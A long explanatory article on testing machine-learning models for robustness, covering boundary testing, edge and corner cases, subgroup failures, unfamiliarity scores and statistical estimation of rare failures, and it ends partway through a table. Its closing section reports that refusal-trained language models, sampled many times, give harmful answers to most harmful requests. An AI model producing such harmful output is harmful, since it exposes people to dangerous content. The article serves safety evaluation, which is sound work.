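# Counterfactual, Edge-Case and Boundary Testing of Machine-Learning Models

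## What is being checked when a model is tested for robustness?

Robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs differ in specified ways from those its developers trained or evaluated it on. Testers measure it with deliberately chosen inputs: rare cases, cases close to the boundary between two answers, and pairs that differ in a single detail. The practice draws on software testing, where checking the extremes of a program's input is routine. It matters most where some wrong answers do far more harm than others, as in driving, aviation, medicine and credit.

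### What an accuracy score measures

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or the fields of a form, and returns an answer. The 2024 *Concept Paper*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes it as a parameterised function whose parameters come from training. An algorithm adjusts those parameters until the function's answers fit a large set of examples, the training data. Developers hold back other examples, the test data, and count how often the finished model gets them right.

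Training and test data usually come from the same source, so the test result estimates how well the model will do on new data from that source. EASA calls this generalisation, and sets separate objectives for "adverse conditions", which include rare inputs, inputs from a different source and inputs crafted to fool the model.

Take a bank that trains a model to approve or refuse loans. To keep the arithmetic visible, suppose training has produced a very simple rule, with all sums in thousands of euros:

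score = income − 2 × debt, plus 3 if the applicant lives in district A

The model approves at a score of 20 or more. A real model may have billions of parameters, and its testers could not find the rule by inspecting them. They would see only the applications and the resulting decisions.

The model agrees with the bank's loan officers on 9,900 of 10,000 held-back applications, an accuracy of 99%. Suppose that 40 of the 10,000 come from retired people with small pensions and large savings, and the model refuses all of them, though the officers approved them all. Those 40 errors lower its accuracy by only 0.4 of a percentage point. A kind of applicant who turns up once in 100,000 will probably be missing from the test data altogether, since 10,000 random applications have only about a 10% chance of including at least one.

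*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that scoring by average error not only misses such failures but also discourages developers from looking for them. Because every example counts equally, the score depends most on common inputs and least on the tail of the distribution, where inputs are improbable. If people appear in only a few of the test photographs, errors on those photographs hardly affect the score. The average also leaves out context, so a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a pedestrian is standing beside it. All types of error are weighted equally too, so mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog. A team judged on this score therefore gains almost nothing by fixing a rare but severe failure. Using test data from a different source does not solve the problem,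 because the result is still an average.

The argument is about incentives, and the paper reports no experiment on how developers behave. The obvious reply, weighting each error by its severity, would account for how serious errors are but would not help an applicant missing from the test data, because the test would record no error to weight.

Reporting a single score is also a fairly recent habit. In 1986, Giovanni Guida and Giancarlo Mauri proposed evaluating language systems on a random sample and, separately, on differently worded sentences with the same meaning. Rostamzadeh and colleagues, who cite this proposal, suggest that the success of statistical methods in the 1990s led researchers away from such designs.

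### Three tests of one loan model

A tester who suspects that the bank's data include few retired applicants can make one up, with a pension of 12, no debt and savings of 900. The score is 12 and the model rejects the application. This test with a rare input shows that training gave no weight to savings, perhaps because savings seldom made a difference in the examples.

Testing near the decision boundary uses inputs close to where the model's answer changes. For applicants outside district A with a debt of 10, the model's boundary is at an income of 40. An income of 40 gives 40 − 20 = 20 and an approval, while 39.9 gives 19.9 and a refusal. The task also has a boundary, where the correct answer changes. If the bank's policy is to approve such applicants only from 42 upwards, the model wrongly approves everyone from 40 up to 42. An input's margin is its distance from the model's boundary.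 For an applicant earning 45, the margin is 5, measured in income alone. If the margin is tiny, a rounding error on the form can change the decision.

To make a counterfactual input, a tester changes one feature of an input and keeps the rest fixed. An applicant outside district A with an income of 38 and a debt of 10 scores 18 and is refused. With an address in district A, the same applicant scores 21 and is approved. If the address should not matter, one of those answers is wrong, and the tester does not need to know which. The bonus for district A reflects a spurious correlation, a statistical link in the training data that the model uses although it should not determine the answer. Testers also make changes that should alter the answer. Raising the debt from 5 to 10 at an income of 38 lowers the score from 28 to 18, and the model correctly refuses an applicant it had approved.

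None of these tests can replace another. The retired applicant's score of 12 is well below 20, so a search near the boundary would miss this case. Moving the applicant to district A would raise the score only to 15, and the application would still be refused.

### The debt to software testing

Testers of ordinary programs divide possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, so that one or two members can stand for the whole group. Boundary value analysis adds tests at the ends of each class. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025), a guide to the method as presented in a widely used syllabus for testers, explains that developers are more likely to make mistakes at these boundaries, either by putting a boundary one step too high or too low or by leaving it out.

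Consider a rule that applies from age 18, with ages in whole years. The classes are "17 and under" and "18 and over", and the boundary values between them are 17 and 18. The two-value form of the method tests just those. The three-value form adds the neighbours of each boundary value: 17, 18 and 19 cover the boundary value 18, and full coverage brings in 16 as the neighbour of 17. The extra values catch slips that 17 and 18 miss:

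| Rule as programmed | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| age ≥ 18 (correct) | no | no | yes | yes | – |
| age > 18 | no | no | no | yes | 18 |
| age ≥ 17 | no | yes | yes | yes | 17 |
| age = 18 | no | no | yes | no | 19 |
| age ≠ 17 | yes | no | yes | yes | 16 |

Hamburg and Roman work through a similar case, a login name with a minimum length, and find that the two-value tests expose eight of ten wrong comparisons.

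The method's effectiveness in practice is less settled than its popularity suggests. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) reports that early studies questioned whether it was any better than random testing, and that later ones found it could detect more faults. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) still describes the evidence as unclear, and adds that even for ordinary software there is no clear and objective way to identify the classes or the boundaries between them.

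### Why the method does not transfer directly

Unlike the age rule, a learned model has no written specification of where its boundary should be. Training determines the boundary, so the tester has to find it before asking whether it is in the right place. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) therefore treats testing as exploration of the data space. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the tester looks for inputs where two classes have nearly equal probabilities, as when a model gives a handwritten digit a high probability of being a 5 and also of being a 6.

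That digit example comes from *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025), which also shows why the syllabus method becomes impractical with many inputs. A program that adds two whole numbers needs about five test values for each (the minimum, the maximum, their inner neighbours and something in between), which makes 5² = 25 combinations. A form with ten fields needs 5¹⁰, almost 10 million, and a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 5⁷⁸⁴, a number with 548 digits. Hamburg and Roman say that the method is not readily applicable once several variables act together. It also requires that if two values belong to a class, everything between them does too. This is true of ages but not of photographs, because the pixel-by-pixel midpoint between two pictures of cats is a blurred double exposure that may not be a picture of a cat.

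Robustness testing also covers nonsensical input. A well-specified program has a set response to invalid input, such as rejecting a login name of five characters when the minimum is six. The loan model has no such response, so it gives an application with no income and a debt of *minus* 100 a score of 200 and approves it. Image classifiers usually have to divide their probability among the classes they know, whatever the picture shows. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, cites reports that such networks are often highly confident about images unlike anything in their training data, and that researchers have built completely incoherent images that fool them. Developers can train a language model to reply that a question makes no sense, but that behaviour is also learned and needs testing.

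### The oracle problem

Every test needs a test oracle, a source of the correct answer. In unit testing, which checks one small piece of code at a time, the oracle is the developer, who knows how that piece should behave, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues note. Even then, the oracle can fail. Hamburg and Roman describe a trading fee of 1% with a minimum of €1. Trades of €100.00 and €100.01 both cost €1.00 after rounding, so tests at the boundary cannot show which branch of the program produced the fee.

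Testers of learned models generally have no correct answer to check a new test case against, because developers tend to use machine learning where nobody could write down the rule. Ordinary test data come with answers from past records or from people who labelled them. A bank cannot look up whether an invented loan applicant would have repaid, and it never finds out about the real applicants it refused. The problem is worst near a boundary. A digit drawn halfway between a 5 and a 6 may have no correct answer, and test cases generated by a program often carry the wrong label.

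Testers therefore look for checks that don't require the full answer. One is the metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input. Houben and colleagues give the example of a driving system whose steering angle should stay the same when the contrast of the camera image changes. If the angle changes, the system has made an error, even if nobody knows the right angle. An unchanged angle proves much less, since it could be wrong at every contrast setting. The survey also describes giving the same image to several models and keeping the cases where their outputs differ, which finds errors except those that all the models share.

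### Edge cases, corner cases and outliers

The words for unusual inputs have no agreed meanings, and the choice affects what a tester goes looking for.

EASA defines edge cases and corner cases by how rarely they occur. It describes the operating conditions a component was designed for as parameters with ranges and distributions. An edge case has a rare value on one parameter, and a corner case has rare values on at least two. An outlier falls outside the permitted range of at least one parameter. These definitions come from guidance, and EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

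*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) instead defines edge and corner cases by the limits of parameter ranges. An edge case has exactly one parameter at the limit of its valid range, and the corner cases that a system must handle sit at the vertices of the permitted region. The paper gives the example of a take-off component for speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model inside it covers only altitudes of 0 feet and above, because data from below sea level were lacking. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is therefore an edge case for the model but an ordinary point for the component. Mach 0 at 0 feet is a corner case for the model, but it would hardly count as rare, because every take-off from a sea-level runway begins there.

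*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) finds no unified definition in driving research and notes that authors often use "edge case" and "corner case" interchangeably. It reports one proposal that reserves "corner case" for a rare combination of values that are each normal. A 23-year-old loan applicant who has paid off a mortgage would be a corner case under that proposal but not under EASA's wording, since neither the age nor the paid-off mortgage is rare alone.

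Other authors define corner cases by difficulty. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the assessment catalogue of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, counts data from class boundaries as corner cases. It also counts inputs the system is meant to handle but which are so rare that a random sample would probably lack them, such as a ball rolling into the road from behind a parked vehicle. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) formally defines a corner case as an input for which a perturbation (a controlled change) no larger than some small ε can make the model's answer differ from the true label. This includes inputs the model already gets wrong and inputs it gets right by a thin margin. Houben and colleagues use the broadest of these definitions, which includes any input that leads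 to unexpected or incorrect behaviour.

If corner cases are defined as inputs on which a model fails, the set belongs to that particular model and changes whenever developers retrain it. It also cannot yield a meaningful pass rate, because the model fails every case by definition. A set defined by rarity is easier to fix in advance, but it needs a reference population. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) objects that existing lists of example corner cases ignore the data behind the model. A snow-covered road is hardly unusual for a model trained on Norwegian winters.

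The workable approach is to define unusual inputs by how rare or extreme they are, and to use testing to find out whether the model gets them wrong. An edge case is an input that is rare or extreme on at least one relevant property, relative to a stated population, and that the system is still meant to handle. A corner case is rare or extreme on several properties at once. An outlier is a data point far from most others by some chosen measure, whether or not the system is meant to handle it.

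## How are test cases drawn from rare and unusual data?

Random sampling finds rare cases only as often as they occur. If one input in 1,000 is an edge case, a tester who wants 500 of them has to collect about 500,000 inputs and recognise the edge cases among them. Testers instead use shortcuts, such as listing difficult conditions, searching existing data for groups on which the model does badly, ranking inputs by how unfamiliar they are, or keeping inputs that other models got wrong. These shortcuts find different cases, and all of them distort the measured failure rate.

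### Lists of conditions

Experts can list the kinds of cases they already know to be difficult. The older taxonomy of driving corner cases, which *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* summarises, has five levels. Pixel-level cases come from sensor errors, such as overexposure that whitens much of the image. In domain-level cases, the whole image looks different because of fog or an unfamiliar region. An animal of a kind missing from the training data is an object-level case, and a familiar object in an odd place is a scene-level one. Scenario-level cases unfold over time, as when a pedestrian jumps out from behind a car.

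Lists also let testers score a model on each type of case, which is more useful than a single average. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), by Song, Borg and colleagues, describes a team at Axis Communications, a maker of network cameras, that scores its people-counting software separately for each type of scene because the cameras are installed in such different places. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) advises doing the same for tissue images, with separate scores by patient group, medical characteristics and scanner. Testers can do this only if someone recorded those details with each image.

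Testing combinations of conditions can require many cases. Six conditions with four settings each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and ten test cases for each would mean more than 40,000. Testers can reduce this to a few dozen by requiring only that every pair of settings occurs somewhere in the set, but they may then miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Whether difficulties compound also depends on the model. The same driving paper added artificial fog to a dataset of road scenes with small obstacles and ran two detectors on it, each set to catch 95% of the obstacles. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 26% in clear images to 45% in the lightest fog, while the other's stayed at about 16%.

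A list of rare cases omits whatever its authors did not think of. It can also include cases that are not rare for the model. One driving taxonomy classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, but later systems from BMW and Daimler drive autonomously only in traffic jams.

### Searching the data for weak subgroups

A tester can also search existing data for groups on which the model does worse. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) give the best-known demonstration in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They point out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct diseases, so a good average can hide poor results on one of them. They call this hidden stratification and tried three ways of finding it.

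In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test data by subgroup. One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had labelled subtle. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but roughly a third of the dozen or so misses. The method cannot test subgroups that nobody has thought to list.

*Error auditing* starts with a model's mistakes and looks for what they have in common. A radiologist looked through the errors of a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and compared the two groups by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall,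 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients already under treatment. The model did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. But an auditor has to spot such a pattern by eye, and could easily overlook a subgroup with only a few cases.

*Clustering* automates the search by grouping images with similar internal representations in the model and comparing the groups' error rates. It worked well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. It failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. The AUC for degenerative joint disease was 0.76, against 0.91 overall, but the disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, a difference too small to notice.

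The team also tested a cause directly by removing three quarters of the dolphins from a training set of everyday photographs labelled only by broad category. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%.

These were models from before 2020, and hidden stratification is not inevitable. Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial chest X-ray model in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension form. It did no worse in any subgroup they examined than on the test set as a whole, but this result does not cover subgroups they did not examine.

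Subgroups also overlap, so a simple comparison can lead researchers to attribute errors to the wrong one. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) adjusted for this overlap in mammography. Architectural distortion, a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly linked to misses, although density did affect false alarms. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, still lists hidden stratification as a recurring failure in the field and recommends that developers report subgroup results with confidence intervals.

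Recent work on automated discovery tries to find subgroups without relying on recorded metadata. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for finding subgroups in medical images when the information that would define them is incomplete or missing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a basic problem with clustering. Training pushes a network to discard variation irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine produced the image. If those differences cause errors anyway, they may be hard to find in the representations being clustered.

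Any automated search will also find groups that score poorly only by chance. If a model is 90% accurate everywhere and a program examines 100 separate groups of 20 cases, about four of the groups will score 75% or lower by chance. A weak group found this way is a hypothesis that the tester needs fresh cases to confirm.

### Scoring inputs for unfamiliarity

Outlier scores measure how much each input differs from the training data. They don't require labels for the new inputs, so a tester can score millions of images and inspect the most unusual ones.

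*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* defines a corner case as an observation with a probability of about zero under the training distribution. A corner case is *semantic* if part of the image shows something of an unknown kind, and *co-variate* if the whole image looks different from the training data but its content is familiar.

To detect co-variate cases, the paper reduces each image to a short list of numbers taken from inside the model and estimates how densely the training images cluster around those values. The model was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes. The density score separated Cityscapes images from Indian street scenes with an AUC above 0.99, though the Indian pictures also came from different cameras, which probably helped. For artificial fog on Cityscapes images, the AUC was only about 0.85. It ranged from 0.68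 in the lightest fog to 0.985 in the densest, and the driving models' performance fell as the fog thickened. This is encouraging because the fog that was hardest to detect also did the least harm, but the evidence covers only three fog levels. A simpler score, the model's uncertainty averaged over the image, performed badly. Its AUC on the Indian scenes was about 0.10 for one model, which means that model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than about the Cityscapes ones.

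Reconstruction error is another measure. Developers train a second network to reproduce ordinary inputs and treat a poor reproduction as a sign of something unusual. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, use a variant for video, in which a network predicts the next frame and the score is the difference between the predicted and actual frames. They note that an aircraft entering the picture may be unpredictable but irrelevant to driving, so their design counts an error only if it concerns a relevant kind of object in a relevant place. In this first version, they limited relevant objects to eight moving classes, such as people, cars and bicycles, so the design would not count an error caused by a mattress on the motorway.

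Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, take the score from the model's internal activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce as they process an input. One version estimates the density of the training data's activations around those of the new input and takes the negative logarithm, so that rarer means higher. The other uses distances:

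surprise = a / b

Here *a* is the distance from the new input to the nearest training example that the model puts in the same class, and *b* is the distance from that example to the nearest one in any other class. If *b* = 6, the surprise is 0.5 when *a* = 3 and 1.5 when *a* = 9. In the second case, the input is farther from the nearest example in its predicted class than that example is from any other class.

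On two standard image sets, accuracy fell as Kim and colleagues included more surprising inputs, so the surprise score is related to errors. They warn against simply choosing the inputs with the highest scores, because a picture of a traffic sign would score very high for an animal classifier but be useless for testing it. The score can also depend heavily on which layer of the model it is computed from. For one type of adversarial image (a picture altered slightly to fool the model), the density version had an AUC of 0.996 when computed from one layer of a digit classifier and 0.38 from another.

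Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit classifier 100 times and found that the density version's AUC for adversarial images varied from 0.88 to 0.96 across runs. The distance version was steadier and averaged 0.97 on those images and 0.84 on realistic corruptions such as changed contrast. These figures measure how well the score separates altered images from unaltered ones, regardless of whether the model classified them correctly.

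A model can be right about unusual inputs and wrong about inputs that an unfamiliarity score rates as ordinary. A loan applicant with an income of five million euros is an extreme outlier, but the model from the previous section is right to approve the loan. That model's error on the pensioner with large savings comes from giving savings no weight. For the same reason, a score computed from the model's internal values would treat the pensioner like any other applicant with an income of 12 and no debt.

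Mislabelled examples can also get high scores. If a score compares each example with others that share its recorded label, a handwritten 7 recorded as a 1 will look like a very strange 1. Someone then has to separate the rare cases at the top of the ranking from clerical errors and damaged files. Noise in the training data can hide rare cases, because a strange input near a noisy training example gets a low score. *Corner case data description and detection* measures distances to the centre of several neighbours to reduce this dependence on single examples.

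### Keeping what existing models get wrong

A tester who wants errors can select for them directly. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the test set ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassified. For example, they downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies and discarded every one that either of two versions of the classifier got right or gave more than a 15% probability of being a dragonfly. That left 8,925 pictures. They cut these to 1,452 by limiting how often the same confusion could appear, then picked 80 clear pictures by hand. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes.

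The manual step matters because the labels came from users of photo-sharing sites. If a photograph is wrongly labelled, the model's correct answer doesn't match the label, so the picture counts as a failure and passes the filter.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, although ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on typical pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Models not used in the filtering also did badly, and the best reported result, from a newer type of network, was 28.2%. These scores are now out of date, but they showed that different models shared the same weaknesses. Many errors seemed to come from backgrounds. For example, classifiers labelled a picture "hummingbird" when it showed only a feeder.

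Selection by failure misses cases that the filtering model got right, including some that a different model would get wrong. It also makes the score hard to interpret. ResNet-50's accuracy is near zero because of how the researchers chose the pictures, and models that resemble ResNet-50 are also at a disadvantage. The score doesn't measure how common such pictures are, either. The 80 dragonflies were about one in 1,000 of those downloaded, and the team could have picked hundreds more.

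### From a curated set to a failure rate in use

Sets of rare cases are usually small, which makes their scores imprecise. If a model gets 18 of 20 rare cases right, its observed accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 18 or more right, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 18 or fewer right. If the model gets 180 of 200 right, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

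Even a precise score on a curated set is not a failure rate in use, because the set contains rare cases in the wrong proportion. Suppose edge cases make up 0.1% of use and the model fails on 30% of them, while it fails on 0.1% of ordinary cases. In a million uses:

| | Uses | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Ordinary cases | 999,000 | 0.1% | 999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.13% | 1,299 |

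Edge cases cause 300 of the 1,299 failures, or about 23%, though they make up only one use in a thousand. A test set with equal numbers of edge and ordinary cases would show a failure rate of about 15%, more than 100 times the rate in use.

The figure that matters depends on the application. Song and colleagues report that the people-counting team can largely ignore corner cases, because missing one person in an unusual hat hardly changes the daily total. For a security camera, detecting an intruder crawling beneath it matters most.

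A tester who knows how common each group is can correct the proportion by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of use. Suppose edge cases make up 0.1% of use, and the model fails on 300 of 1,000 edge cases and 1 of 1,000 ordinary ones. The overall failure rate is then 0.001 × 30% + 0.999 × 0.1%, or about 0.13% again. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the ordinary cases, because one failure in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.56%. The result also depends on the share of edge cases. If that share were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the overall rate would be 0.16%.

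*Active testing* applies the same correction to individual inputs. The tester has a large pool of unlabelled inputs from ordinary use and can afford correct answers for only some of them. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, pick inputs at random but give a higher chance to those on which they expect the model to do badly. A plain average over these picks would overstate the failure rate, so each result gets a weight:

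v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M the number of inputs to label, m the position of this pick in the sequence, and q the probability of choosing this input at that step. If all remaining inputs are equally likely to be chosen at each step, every weight is 1. In a pool of 1,000 with 100 inputs to label, a failure on the first pick counts as 0.19 of a failure if that input was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform selection, and as 4.6 failures if it was a fifth as likely. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by M, and on average it equals the rate for the whole pool.

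In experiments on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. The gain depends on predicting where the model will fail. When Kossen and colleagues used a small network's own uncertainty to predict its failures, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, presumably because the network was confident in some of its mistakes. A different kind of model that needed less compute worked better.

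*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to language models. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds easily obtained predictions from another model. These would generally bias the estimate if used alone, so the method uses them to reduce the estimate's random error and uses the weighted, labelled cases to keep it unbiased.

All of this requires that every input in the pool had a known, nonzero chance of selection. ImageNet-A does not meet that condition, because its filter excluded every picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. An edge case that a tester invented has no selection probability either. The pool also has to represent the inputs the model receives in use. If a failure is so rare that the pool probably contains no example of it, the tester needs the separate methods of rare-event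 estimation.

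## How can the probability of a rare failure be estimated?

A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would make a one-in-a-million mistake about 1,000 times a day, even if no input in a tester's pool triggered it. To estimate such small probabilities, testers either make the failure more common in their tests and then correct for the change, or extrapolate from near misses.

An image classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, so a failure is rare only if the inputs that cause it are rare. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from probabilities it has computed. The same question can therefore get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The failure rate in use is the probability of failure on each input, averaged over the inputs the model receives, so it accounts for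 both rare inputs and rare outputs.

### Why plain sampling fails

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses and a tester draws 500 samples. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%, in which case the estimated failure rate is zero. The smallest possible nonzero estimate, from a single failure, is 1/500, which is 20 times too high.

For a true probability P and n samples, the typical error as a fraction of P is

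√((1 − P)/(n × P))

Here that is about 450%. Reducing it to 13% would take more than half a million samples.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an estimate of zero also cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A run without failures sets an upper limit on the rate, but after 500 samples that limit is about 0.6%, or 60 times the true rate in this example.

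### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Write p(y) for the probability that the tested model produces output y, and q(y) for its probability under the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

P = sum over all y of p(y) × h(y)

P = sum over all y of q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing by q(y) in the second line turns P into an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. The tester samples from the proposal, gives each failure the weight p(y)/q(y), adds up the weights and divides by the number of samples. On average the result equals P, provided the proposal can produce every failure that the model can.

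Suppose the proposal fails 10% of the time, and each failing output is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the model. Each failure therefore has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples the tester sees about 50 failures, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, which matches the model's true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.7, so the relative error is 6.7/50, or about 13%.

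The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight would then equal P, so a single sample would be enough. However, a tester would need to know P already to build that proposal.

Real proposals tend to find some failures more easily than others. Suppose the model's failures are split evenly between English and French, with a total probability of 0.00005 for each language. The proposal produces the English ones 10% of the time, with a weight of 0.0005, and the French ones once in 100,000 samples, with a weight of 5. In 99.5% of runs of 500 samples, no French failure appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In the rest, a French failure appears and the estimate jumps to about 0.01, or 100 times the true value. The average over all runs is still correct, but a tester who made ten runs would probably get ten similar answers, all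 too low, and have no reason to doubt them.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, a method from 1951, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). The method needs a measure of how close an input is to causing a failure. For an image classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. The difference reaches zero when the classifier's answer changes.

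The tester might start with 1,000 slightly altered copies of one photograph and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level. The program duplicates these until there are 1,000 again, then changes each one at random in small steps, rejecting any step that would lower its score below the level. It repeats this process until the level reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so four rounds at 10% give 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

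Webb and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to formal verification, which means proving that no failing input exists. Such a proof is usually infeasible for large networks, and a single counterexample shows only that the network isn't perfect. They argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so the useful measure is the share of inputs that fail.

The failing share may also be exactly zero, and the program would then keep raising the level forever. To prevent this, the program stops once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and reports zero. Failures may still be possible when it reports zero, but their estimated probability is below the threshold. The result also applies only to the inputs the tester specified. If one in a million altered copies of a photograph causes a failure, the rate at which a camera meets such pictures in use can differ from that. The method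 also depends on scores that rise as inputs get closer to a failure. If the inputs around a failure all have low scores, the program may discard them before it finds the failure.

### Rare inputs to language models

Small steps are easy to take with pixels but hard with text, because changing even one word can make a large difference. Wu and Hilton were the first to state the estimation problem formally for language models. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of artificial text, such as random hexadecimal digits or random English words. The methods had to estimate how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely next token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference values, picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

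One method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that favours tokens likely to push the model towards the target output. Another, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare probability from its tail, so it does not need to find a failing input. The better of its two versions splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

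Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it finds failures. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, so an estimate based on search would be zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

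These were toy problems in which each input token was drawn independently and the failure was a single token that a developer could simply block.

Such methods are hard to judge because their estimates can be wrong by factors of thousands in either direction. Wu and Hilton gave each estimate a penalty of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which their search methods often returned, so they adjusted the estimates before scoring them. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester does not have in practice.

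Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this with a score that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The score is also *proper*, meaning that reporting an honest best estimate gives the best expected result. On the same benchmark, they tested a version of multilevel splitting that works on the model's internal values, where small steps are possible. When the score penalized both kinds of error about equally, splitting scored better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination scored better because its estimates tend to be too high. That bias may suit a tester screening for catastrophic failures, but a team that has to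 investigate every alarm would waste time on false ones.

The reference values are uncertain too. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion runs contain only about four hits, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. The splitting method can also reach internal states that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification.

### Rare outputs to a single query

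Most safety evaluations sample only one or a few answers per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much this can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, to five small open models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. They used no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Another model, the judge, decided which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

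| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
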